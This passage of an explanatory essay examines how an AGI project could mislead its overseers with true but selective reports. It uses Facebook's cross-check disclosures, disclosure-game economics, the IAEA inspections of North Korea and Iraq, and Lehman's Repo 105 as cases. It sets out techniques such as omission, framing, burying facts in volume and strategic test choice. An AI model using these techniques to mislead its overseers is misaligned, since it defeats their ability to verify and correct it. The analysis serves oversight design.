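# Selective and technically true disclosure by an AGI project to its overseers

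## How a true report can mislead

Selective disclosure means reporting some relevant facts and withholding others, so that the reader forms a wrong picture. Every sentence in such a report can be accurate. This matters wherever one organisation has to rely on another's account of itself, as a bank's supervisor relies on the bank's books. It would matter a great deal for an AGI project, meaning a company, state programme or multinational body building AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. The project's overseers would get most of their information about it from the project itself. These overseers are all the bodies with a right to know what the project is doing: regulators, courts, legislatures, boards, outside evaluators, and partner states, which are governments that share in the project or depend on it by agreement but do not run it.

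Facebook's dealings with its Oversight Board in 2021 are a useful first case because the record is public and the disputed sentence was probably true.

### The cross-check case

In May 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook (renamed Meta that October) funds to review its decisions about what users may post, ruled on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook had referred the case itself and asked specifically how to treat the accounts of political leaders. The referral did not mention cross-check, a system that sends posts by certain prominent users for extra human review before Facebook removes them. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says the company built the system to prevent over-enforcement, the removal of posts that break no rule. Facebook mentioned cross-check only when the Board asked whether Trump's page or account had gone through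 ordinary moderation.

In its ruling, the Board asked Facebook to publish the error rate of cross-check decisions beside that of ordinary ones. Facebook declined, saying that it had no system for making the comparison and that its accuracy measurements were not built to review the "small number of decisions" that went through cross-check. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that cross-check had grown to include at least 5.8 million users in 2020, based on documents that former employee Frances Haugen had taken from the company. In October, the Board wrote in its *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021* that the Facebook team that supplied its information had "not been fully forthcoming" and had at times left out relevant facts or given incomplete ones.

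The sentence about a small number of decisions was true by Facebook's own figures. Facebook told the Board that it completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day on average, and it later put its total at about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Cross-check would then account for roughly one decision in ten thousand. The Journal's 5.8 million is a count of users, so the two numbers can both be right. But someone who hears "a small number of decisions" will wrongly assume that the programme was small. At a briefing in September, Facebook explained that teams handling millions of decisions a day do see such numbers as small, but it recognised that the phrase could come across as misleading.

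That explanation is plausible, and the Board's account does not prove that whoever drafted the reply meant to deceive. The Board also admitted that it had never directly asked how big the programme was. But Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential internal review from 2019, which the Journal obtained: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." So at least some people in the company knew two years earlier that its public description was wrong. It is not known whether the people who answered the Board had read the review. Haugen accused the company of repeatedly lying to the Board, though the Board itself did not use that word.

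### Omission, framing and burying in volume

The plainest way to mislead with the truth is to omit a relevant fact. The Trump referral is one example. In another, Facebook described cross-check as a system of additional review but did not mention that some flagged posts were never reviewed and stayed up. The Journal reported that up to 90% went unreviewed, citing an internal document from 2019. Facebook replied that the older numbers came from anecdotal cases and that moderators now reviewed 84% of such posts, which still left about one in six unreviewed.

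Framing is choosing the wording, comparison, threshold or average that makes true facts look better than they are. One example is counting decisions when the reader cares about people. A subtler example is Meta's repeated assurance that the same policies applied to everyone. Meta did have one set of rules, but only specialised reviewers could apply its exceptions, such as the allowance for newsworthy posts. About 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for enforcement reached those reviewers through cross-check. Posts by listed users always reached them before removal. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (December 2022) called the assurance misleading for this reason.

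Burying in volume means handing over a significant fact inside so much material that the reader is unlikely to find it. Facebook did not do this; if anything, the Board complained that its answers were too thin. Company accounts supply better examples. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) notes that the average annual report filed with the US securities regulator grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and that General Electric's for 2014 ran to 103,484 words on 257 pages. Length alone proves little about motive, since a large conglomerate has a lot to report, and that is part of the reason volume hides facts so well.

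None of these methods requires a lie, meaning a statement that the speaker believes to be false. But a misleading truth can be close to a lie, and the law of half-truths sometimes treats it much like a falsehood. Facebook told the Board in 2021 that it did not practise "whitelisting", which it defined as exempting certain accounts or pages from enforcement of its rules. During the later inquiry, Meta disclosed a separate mechanism called "technical corrections", automatic exceptions that overrode almost any attempt to enforce a particular rule against a particular account. The company was applying about a thousand of them a day. Each one covered a single type of violation, so perhaps no account was exempt from all the rules, and the denial may be true on a strict enough reading. Meta then acknowledged that corrections by different teams had accumulated on the same accounts, so that some of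 those accounts escaped many enforcement actions. It described this as inadvertent.

Legitimate secrecy is different again, and the same inquiry has an example. The Board repeatedly asked for the list of users who were entitled to cross-check. Meta refused, saying that this would breach its legal duties on privacy. After almost five months it supplied a list without names, giving at most the type of account, the country, the language and two broad categories. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts listed, even the country or language was missing and neither category applied. The Board, which had taken legal advice, thought that Meta could have disclosed much more, and it could say so because it knew what was missing. It could also report that Meta had answered 58 of its 74 questions fully, 11 partly and five not at all. An open refusal may be unjustified and may do real damage to oversight,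 but it leaves the reader aware of the gap, whereas an unannounced omission leaves the reader thinking that the account is complete.

An overseer can test whether each declared fact is true, which nuclear inspectors call correctness. It is much harder to test completeness, which is whether the declaration includes everything it should. The same is true when AI developers have to describe their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that there are methods for checking whether a developer used the data it disclosed, but checking that it disclosed all of the data is very difficult for anyone who does not already know which items to look for. For some facts about how a developer acquired its data, they expect that verification may have to be prompted by people who know the reported information is wrong, such as data workers or vendors.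 Similarly, the Board learned that Facebook's cross-check applied by asking, but the scale of cross-check emerged only through a leak.

### Who would be reading an AGI project's reports

An AGI project would have good reasons to tell its various audiences different amounts. The public would get the least, since thieves, rival developers and hostile governments can read whatever the public can. A regulator bound by confidentiality could see test results, incident records and security arrangements. It is harder to decide what to tell a partner state, which may have paid for part of the project and staked its own security on it. Those are reasons to tell it nearly everything, but it also has intelligence services and perhaps AI companies of its own, which is a reason to withhold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the methods that produced them.

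An AGI project's reasons for redacting its reports can be both real and convenient. Suppose the project removes passages from its risk report before sharing it with a partner state. The redaction can protect a training method, but it can also hide an embarrassing test result, and the partner cannot tell from the gap which was removed. If every reader receives a different version, nobody outside the project may be able to compare them.

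No multinational AGI project exists yet, so the nearest evidence comes from frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes these companies as holding the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. That advantage makes selective disclosure possible. The report cites the tobacco industry as a warning, because companies distorted the public's understanding even though the evidence existed, and litigation eventually revealed what they had withheld. The lesson it draws is that transparency alone is insufficient and that disclosure needs independent verification.

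Tobacco, along with pharmaceuticals and chemicals, is also where Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, found the patterns for their classification. They sort the ways in which a developer can obstruct the flow of evidence about risk into four kinds:

- information generation: influencing what research gets done, and how
- information visibility: controlling what the developer shares inside and outside the organisation
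- perceived credibility: shaping how others interpret the evidence and how far they trust it
- acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting any recognition of the risk

Omission and burying in volume both belong under visibility, and framing belongs mostly under credibility. The classification is wider than the three methods because it also covers what happens before anyone writes a report. The cross-check case includes an example of this. When the Board asked whether listed users got lighter penalties, Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research on the point. The Board was troubled that Meta had either chosen not to track this or failed to disclose it, and could not tell from outside which was true. If the data did not exist, a duty to hand over relevant records would not have produced them. This is presumably why Ezell and Bucknall discuss mandating experiments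 as one remedy.

### Why silence ought not to pay

According to a well-known argument, overseers need not worry much about omission. Suppose a developer has run a safety test that gives a score from 1 (alarming) to 10 (reassuring), and it can withhold the score but not forge it. A developer with a 10 will certainly publish. Readers therefore know that a silent developer has at most a 9, and they assume it is average for the group from 1 to 9. The developer with a 9 would look worse than it is by staying silent, so it publishes too. Silence now means 8 or less, so the developer with an 8 publishes, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score until only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. Readers then correctly treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom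 each derived it in 1981 for a sender who can prove any true claim.

Disclosure usually has drawbacks, which for an AGI project could include giving useful information to a rival or a thief. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that such drawbacks stop unravelling only if they outweigh what the sender gains by disclosing.

Silence is harder to interpret when the reader doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. In his model, the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who does have some can pretend to have none. A sender with no evidence can't prove that it has none. The reader can no longer assume that silence means the worst news, because some silent senders have nothing to report, and senders with bad news can hide among them.

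Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has passed some danger threshold, say in its ability to help with a biological weapon. The developer runs the relevant test 80% of the time, the test is always right, and the developer publishes only reassuring results. In 20% of cases the developer doesn't run the test, and in another 24% (80% of 30%) it runs the test and gets a bad result, so the overseer hears nothing in 44% of cases. These include all of the 30% in which the model is past the threshold, because the developer publishes nothing about such a model whether or not it runs the test. An overseer who hears nothing should therefore raise the estimate from 30% to 30/44, or 68%.

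In general, if *p* is the estimate beforehand and *q* the chance that the developer ran the test, the estimate after silence should be *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). With *p* at 30%:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance of silence | What the overseer should believe after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 65% | 46% |
| 80% | 44% | 68% |
| 99% | 31% | 98% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

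A naive reader, one who draws no conclusion from silence, stays at 30% in every row.

The bottom row is the case Grossman and Milgrom describe, in which concealment achieves nothing. One row up, where testing is nearly universal, it achieves almost nothing. At 80%, a developer with an alarming result gains something by keeping quiet, because the overseer's suspicion rises only to 68% when the truth is 100%. An honest developer that never ran the test is harmed, because the overseer's suspicion of its model more than doubles. The less testing the overseer believes is happening, the better silence hides a bad result. An overseer therefore learns something valuable just from knowing which tests took place, even before it sees any results.

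The example makes one assumption in the developer's favor, that the decision to test does not depend on how dangerous the model is. If the developer tends to skip the tests it expects to go badly, then for the same overall rate of testing, silence is stronger evidence of danger than the table indicates.

A developer's choice of test can make even a true published result misleading. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) models a sender who picks a test that the reader cannot observe, sees the outcome in private, and then decides how much of it to disclose. The disclosure must be true but can be incomplete. Because the sender cannot prove which test it ran, it has only a limited ability to prove what it learned, even when it wants to. An AI developer with twenty ways of testing for the same capability is in much the same position when it publishes one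 reassuring score.

Theory does not settle how serious these problems are in practice. In one version of the model in *Random Disclosure Costs*, senders may or may not hold information, as in Dye's model, but they do not withhold it strategically, and they disclose more than Dye's model predicts. This result depends on assumptions about costs and readers' beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out how real people interpret silence.

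### What readers do in the laboratory

In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) paired subjects as sender and receiver. The sender saw a secret number and could either report it truthfully or withhold it, and the receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. By the unravelling argument, senders should report every number except the lowest. Instead, they disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld varied with what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers.

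Subjects got better at this only when they learned the true number after each of many rounds, and play then moved towards unravelling. Overseers seldom get such regular feedback. A regulator usually finds out what a company withheld only after a leak, a lawsuit or an accident, and it does not get thirty rounds of feedback on the same company.

Feedback did not solve the problem of needless complexity, the closest laboratory equivalent to burying information in volume. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, 294 people played 30 rounds each, switching at random between sender and receiver. The secret number now ran from 1 to 10, and the sender had to report it truthfully but could choose the length of the report, from 1 to 20. The computer then produced that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A report of length 1 showed the answer directly. A report of length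 20 also contained everything the receiver needed, but as a sum to work out within 60 seconds.

Senders tended to write long, complex reports when the secret number was low and short, simple ones when it was high. When the number was 1 or 2, they chose a length of 15 or more over 72% of the time. When it was 9 or 10, they chose a length of 5 or less over 72% of the time. If receivers had read complexity as a bad sign, senders should have kept their reports simple for every number above the lowest. Instead, the strategy misled receivers, who on average guessed 1.18 too high when the number was 1 and 0.94 too high when it was 2, but only about 0.4 too low when it was 9 or 10. A sender with a 2 could expect a payoff 71.4% higher than if receivers had been fully sceptical. Receivers improved over the 30 rounds, but in the second half they still guessed too high when the number was low or middling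 and the report was long.

Receivers guessed too high on long reports even though they knew in general that long reports meant bad news. After the last round, the experimenters asked everyone what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 figures. The average answer was 2.5, while the true average was 3.6 and the receivers' average guess during play had been 4.2. So when asked in general, people if anything exaggerated how bad the news was, but with a particular long report in front of them they trusted their own arithmetic. Only 12.6% of subjects held beliefs that counted as naive about complexity, but 33.8% overestimated how well they had done on a separate addition test. A statistical model of the guesses needed both the naivety and the overconfidence to reproduce the pattern.

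It is debatable how far this result applies to a regulator. The subjects were 25 or younger and played for small sums, and the median guess was correct for every secret number, so much of the effect came from large errors by a minority. The subjects also had only a minute, while an agency has months and can assign a team to the document. But the subjects knew exactly which numbers to add, whereas someone reading several hundred pages on the safety of an AI model doesn't know in advance which footnote and table together amount to a warning. Expertise may also help less than one would hope, if readers' confidence in their own reading is part of the problem.

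A milder way to mislead with a true report is to be vague. In the experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, senders again had to be truthful but could report a range that contained the true value. When the rules required precision, which would exclude a phrase like "a small number of decisions", senders conveyed more information and naive receivers were better off.

These games leave out the common practice of choosing a true statement because it will create a false belief, which psychologists call paltering. Todd Rogers and colleagues studied it in negotiations in *Artful Paltering* (2017) and treated it as a form of deception distinct from both lying and passive omission. They found that people who palter consider themselves honest because their words were true, while the people they mislead judge them by the impression those words created. The people who were misled also judged paltering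 to be especially unethical when it answered a direct question.

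## Nuclear declarations by North Korea and Iraq

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without such weapons promise not to acquire them and report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors. Before 1991, those inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared. They went to the sites on its list, counted and measured the material there, and compared the results with the state's records. Iraq passed these inspections while running an undeclared nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors learned from this failure that a declaration can be correct without being complete.

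The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. Hans Blix was head of the IAEA at the time. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) recalled that several inspections in 1991 followed up information from a government and helped uncover important parts of the programme.

The law was only part of the problem. The standard safeguards agreement covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state had listed it. It also let the IAEA ask for a "special inspection" at other locations if the state's information was inadequate. But former IAEA officials recall in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a US government laboratory, that nobody was using that clause. A request implied that the state was under suspicion, and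 the IAEA was reluctant to make one.

### North Korea's hundred grams

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it gave the IAEA its initial report, which was supposed to cover all its nuclear material. The important item was plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A state must reprocess the fuel, chemically separating out the plutonium, before it can use the plutonium in a weapon. North Korea said that it had run only one reprocessing campaign at its Radiochemical Laboratory in Yongbyon, in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the country declared about 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a few damaged fuel rods. That amount is too small for even a crude bomb.

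The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the enclosures where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium, to pick up traces of dust. North Korea allowed this although it had no obligation to. "They didn't know how powerful it was," one of the former officials says in the PNNL history. The IAEA had only recently gained access to the technique, because of its work in Iraq, and had not yet had time to publicise what it could do. The check worked partly because it was new, since a state that knew about it might have cleaned the boxes more carefully or refused.

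The dust showed when the plutonium had been through the laboratory. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium starts with almost none. After *t* years, a fraction 2^(−*t*/14.3) of the plutonium-241 is left and the rest has turned into americium, which decays so slowly that its own losses hardly matter over a few years. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is therefore

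2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

which is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If North Korea had run a single campaign in 1990, every swipe in the summer of 1992 should have given a ratio near 0.10. Albright reports that the analyses instead pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The ratio does not depend on how much plutonium there is, so this method needs only a speck of dust but can't show whether a campaign produced grams or kilograms. A swipe that mixes dust from two campaigns will give a ratio between the two, so a single odd result would have been weak evidence. Several distinct ratios are much harder to explain with one campaign.

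In a second check, the IAEA compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, so the ratio of the two shows how long the fuel was irradiated. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same ratio. North Korea's did not match, and Blix compared them to two gloves that don't fit. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium in total.

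North Korea replied that waste from a small separation experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly accounted for uneven irradiation in the reactor. Some US and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

The 100 grams that North Korea showed the inspectors were real, and its description of them may have been partly true. But if the IAEA's analysis was right, North Korea's claim that there had been only one campaign was false. This is a less pure case of misleading with the truth than Facebook's "small number of decisions", because an initial report is supposed to be a full inventory, so an omission makes it wrong.

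### The waste sites and the special inspection

The samples did not show how much plutonium was missing. According to Albright, the inspectors considered that the extra plutonium might have come from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, in which case it would amount to a few tens of grams at most, or from the newer reactor at Yongbyon, in which case it could be several kilograms. The newer reactor had shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt mention suspicions that North Korea removed some or all of the fuel then. Estimates based partly on intelligence put the total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. Albright warned that such figures might be too high because no analyst wanted to be the one who had underestimated.

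Waste could help settle the question because it keeps traces of the fuel it came from. In September 1992, inspectors visited a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory that seemed to have one storey and was under military control. They saw no sign of a basement but had no equipment that could have found a hidden one. Earlier US satellite photographs showed the same building with two storeys. Later pictures showed earth pushed up around the lower storey, and trenches that suggested pipes from the laboratory. A second site had once had the layout typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors, including one in Iraq, but earth and landscaping had since covered it. North Korea had instead declared a nearby waste site that was new and barely used.

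In May 1992, North Korea had invited IAEA officials to visit any site they liked, but it now withdrew the offer for these two sites, saying that they were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. The IAEA formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. Its board saw the satellite pictures and backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

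An AGI project might well raise objections similar to North Korea's. North Korea argued that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from the United States, a hostile power, and that opening one military site would lead to demands for others. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that its own analysis of the samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided they did not make the inspection less effective. The reply was good, but it would have been much weaker if the photographs had been the IAEA's only evidence.

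On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had refused access, and referred the matter to the Security Council. The board found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to weapons. Because the refusal was sufficient grounds, the IAEA could act without proving what was in the basement.

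The IAEA did not get the answer, however. Its *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records months of telexes and a September visit to Pyongyang, where North Korean officials declined to discuss the inconsistencies and demanded that the agency admit its partiality. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor. The IAEA wanted to choose a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core, because their irradiation would show whether this was still the original fuel from 1986. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample rods from the storage pond instead. The rods in the pond were genuine, but nobody could have told where in the core each had been, so the measurements would have been meaningless. The inspectors refused, and North Korea finished unloading the reactor too quickly for them to select any rods.

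The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) stated that the agency had never been able to verify North Korea's initial report. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, describes a further weakness in the October 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea, which froze five listed facilities but did not deal specifically with undeclared ones. The freeze held for eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

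### What a material balance can find

For declared material, inspectors can use arithmetic. The IAEA's term for the remainder is "material unaccounted for", and the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books, and the closing stock is the amount inspectors find. In a store that holds separate items, such as sealed containers, the difference should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, though it may be just an accounting mistake. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some difference is normal because measurements are inexact and material sticks to pipes and filters.

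Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. By its records, 60 kg should remain. If inspectors measure 57 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. If the combined measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kg, a shortfall of 3 kg or more would appear about one year in fifteen even with nothing missing. If someone had stolen 2 kg, the balance would still show no shortfall about one year in six. A shortfall is therefore a reason to investigate, but the balance alone can't establish whether anyone stole plutonium.

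A larger limitation is that the formula can reveal a loss only if the material was in the accounts to begin with. If North Korea separated plutonium in 1989 and never entered it in the opening stock, the balance could still be exactly zero every year. A balance of an AGI project's computing power would likewise miss a data centre that the project had never listed. The swipes were useful because they did not rely on North Korea's figures.

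### The Additional Protocol

Because of the Iraq and North Korea cases, the IAEA's members decided to strengthen the safeguards system. The agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997 to provide for measures that needed legal authority beyond the existing agreements, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must declare its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when no nuclear material is involved, workshops that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, exports of that equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and can take environmental samples where they need to resolve a question.

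The IAEA's Additional Protocol doesn't prove that a declaration is complete, but it makes an incomplete one harder to keep consistent. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges. If the state makes them at a declared workshop, the workshop's output has to match the declared uses of its centrifuges. If the state buys them abroad, the seller's government may have reported the export. The state must then hide the workshop or the purchase as well as the plant, and each omission is something else that inspectors, satellites or suppliers might notice. The protocol binds only the states that agree to it, and those hiding a nuclear program are the least likely to agree.

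### Iraq's 12,000 pages

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to account for its weapons programmes. Iraq answered on 7 December with a declaration of about 12,000 pages, saying it had no banned weapons. Few people were inclined to believe it. The New York Times (2002) reported that, according to leaders of the inspection team, Iraq had delivered at least eight "full and complete" declarations over the previous decade, each of which later turned out to omit entire programmes.

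Blix was now head of UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, called Iraq's declaration "rich in volume but poor in new information about weapons issues". Inspectors already had most of the supporting documents. The nuclear part went to the IAEA, whose *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* describes seven volumes, six of them about the programme before 1991.

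There is little evidence that Iraq used the volume of its declaration to bury information. The Council had demanded a full account, and a short one would have looked evasive too. Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, also credited Iraq with a good deal of new material on missiles and biotechnology covering the period since 1998. Some of it was incriminating. Iraq declared imports of missile parts that breached UN sanctions, and a panel of experts concluded from Iraq's own data that one of its missiles could fly further than the 150 kilometres allowed.

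One omission did look deliberate. In 1999 Iraq had admitted importing about 650 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, but it did not declare this import in 2002. The 2002 declaration included the same document as in 1999, but without the table that listed the import and with the pages renumbered. Blix said the amount was enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. The inspectors caught the omission because they could compare the document with the earlier version.

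A comparison similar to a material balance revealed another gap. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the figure at 13,000. An inspector had found the document in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi minders took it from her. Iraq handed it over after inspections resumed in 2002. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February 2003, Blix told the Council that it "must not jump to the conclusion" that these weapons existed, but he could not exclude the possibility.

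By then his inspectors had visited more than 300 sites and found no banned weapons except a few empty chemical munitions. Their chemical and biological samples had so far been consistent with Iraq's declarations. Tips from intelligence agencies had led them to some sites that held nothing banned. In North Korea, the intelligence had supported what the inspectors' own measurements already suggested, but in Iraq it was increasingly at odds with their findings.

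The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up to search for weapons of mass destruction, worked until September 2004. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, the group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons in 2003, but thought Saddam Hussein was eager to restart his weapons programmes eventually. Iraq's declaration was therefore true on the main point, even though it was unconvincing, left things out, and came from a government with a long record of concealment.

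### The cost of false suspicion

Iraq could not prove its case largely because of how it had disarmed. It said that it had destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons itself in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and it had little evidence of this. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure how much had been poured into the ground so long before. Iraq was in the position of Dye's sender who has no evidence and can't prove that it has none.

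Blix openly told the Council that the burden of proof was on Iraq. A person accused of possessing illegal weapons may go free for lack of evidence, he said, but a state that had used such weapons would have to produce evidence that it no longer had them. If it could not, the inspectors had to report that the absence of the weapons was "not assured". This was a reasonable rule for inspectors, and they applied it carefully, but problems arise when governments take "not assured" to mean that the weapons are present.

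An unconvincing declaration counts as evidence of hidden weapons only if an innocent state would probably have done better. Suppose an overseer is 70% sure that a state is hiding weapons, and expects a state that is hiding them to give a poor account 95% of the time. If an innocent state would give a poor account only 20% of the time, a poor account should raise the overseer's estimate to 92%. But if the innocent state destroyed its weapons unobserved and kept few records, it might give a poor account 80% of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 73%. Iraq was probably much closer to the second case.

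Governments treated the declaration as if it were the first. US Secretary of State Colin Powell said on 19 December that it "totally fails" to meet the Council's demands (Rhem, 2002, *Iraq Declaration 'Totally Fails' to Meet U.N. Requirements*). The day before, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the British government, had noted that the new material did not change its view, and that Iraq had not tried to address the points in the UK's own dossier, which asserted that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons (JIC, 2002, *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration*). Without such weapons, Iraq could have denied the claims, but it had none to hand over and few records to offer instead.

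The declaration did not by itself cause the war, and the United States might have invaded whatever it contained. But suspicion of Iraq had done harm long before the invasion. Blix said that sanctions had taken "a severe toll" until a programme that let Iraq sell oil for food began to ease them, and that full cooperation in 1991 could have avoided a decade of sanctions. Iraq bears much of the blame, because its earlier concealment made its later denials worthless. Such suspicion also harms the overseer, because a state that expects disbelief whatever it declares has little reason to declare anything awkward.

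South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons on its own initiative and then, in Blix's account, won the world's confidence through two years of wholehearted cooperation with inspectors. Iraq began moving toward such cooperation very late. On 12 February 2003, about five weeks before the invasion, it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons, so that inspectors could interview them. An AGI project that deleted a dangerous model with no outsider present and no record that others could check might have to rely on a similar list of the people involved.

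## Debt kept out of the accounts by Lehman Brothers and Greece

A debt is only a promise, so inspectors can't test for it as they can for plutonium dust. Whether it appears in the borrower's accounts depends on accounting rules. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September 2008, and the government of Greece both borrowed money in forms that they recorded as something other than debt. Both had some basis in the rules for doing this, but each also made at least one false statement about it, so neither is a pure case of misleading with the truth.

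### How Repo 105 worked

Banks often raise cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back soon, often the next day, for slightly more than it received. The extra is interest, so a repo is effectively a loan with the securities as collateral, and banks normally account for it as one. The securities stay on the balance sheet, which lists what a firm owns and owes, and the bank records a debt for the cash it must repay.

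Lehman used a variant that it called Repo 105. It handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 in cash, more collateral than such deals normally needed, and used the extra collateral to justify booking the deal as a sale. The securities left the balance sheet, usually for seven to ten days, and Lehman recorded no debt even though it had agreed to buy them back. A version for shares, Repo 108, used $108 of collateral. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner of Lehman's bankruptcy, spent 320 pages on the practice and concluded that it created a "materially misleading picture" of Lehman's finances (*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, 2010).

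Suppose a bank has $100 of equity (its own capital) and $1,900 of debt, so it owns $2,000 of assets. Its leverage, assets divided by equity, is 20. Now it does a Repo 105 deal for $200. It gives up $210 of securities and records in their place $200 of cash and a $10 claim for the extra collateral, so its total assets are still $2,000. It then uses the cash to pay off $200 of other debt, and reports $1,800 of assets, $1,700 of debt and leverage of 18. A few days into the next quarter, it borrows $200 and buys the securities back, which returns its leverage to 20. An ordinary repo would have been recorded as $200 of new debt, offsetting the debt paid off, and the bank would have reported leverage of 20.

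Leverage shows how small a loss would wipe the bank out: 5% of its assets at a leverage of 20, about 5.6% at 18. In mid-2007, investors and rating agencies began pressing investment banks to bring it down. Lehman could sell many of its property assets and loans only at a heavy loss, and low prices would have cast doubt on the values it claimed for the rest. It turned increasingly to Repo 105 instead. Valukas gives these figures, which include Repo 108:

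| Quarter ending | Moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Net leverage leaves out certain assets and divides the rest by tangible equity, which was about $27.2 billion in May 2008. Removing $50.4 billion of assets therefore cut the ratio by 50.4/27.2, or about 1.85, which matches the last row apart from rounding.

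A fact is material if it matters enough that a company must disclose it. In papers on when to reopen a finished balance sheet, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually counted anything that moved net leverage by 0.1 or more as material. Repo 105 lowered Lehman's reported net leverage by 17 to 19 times that amount, which made the firm look safer. But it hardly affected the trend. Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 between November and May, and it would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105.

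### The legal opinion and the warnings

Lehman could not find an American law firm that would give an opinion supporting this treatment under US law. The London firm Linklaters wrote one under English law for Lehman's European subsidiary, so Lehman's American units moved their securities to London when they wanted to use Repo 105. The opinion gave Lehman grounds for calling the transfers sales, but it did not settle whether investors should know that Lehman had promised to buy the securities back within days.

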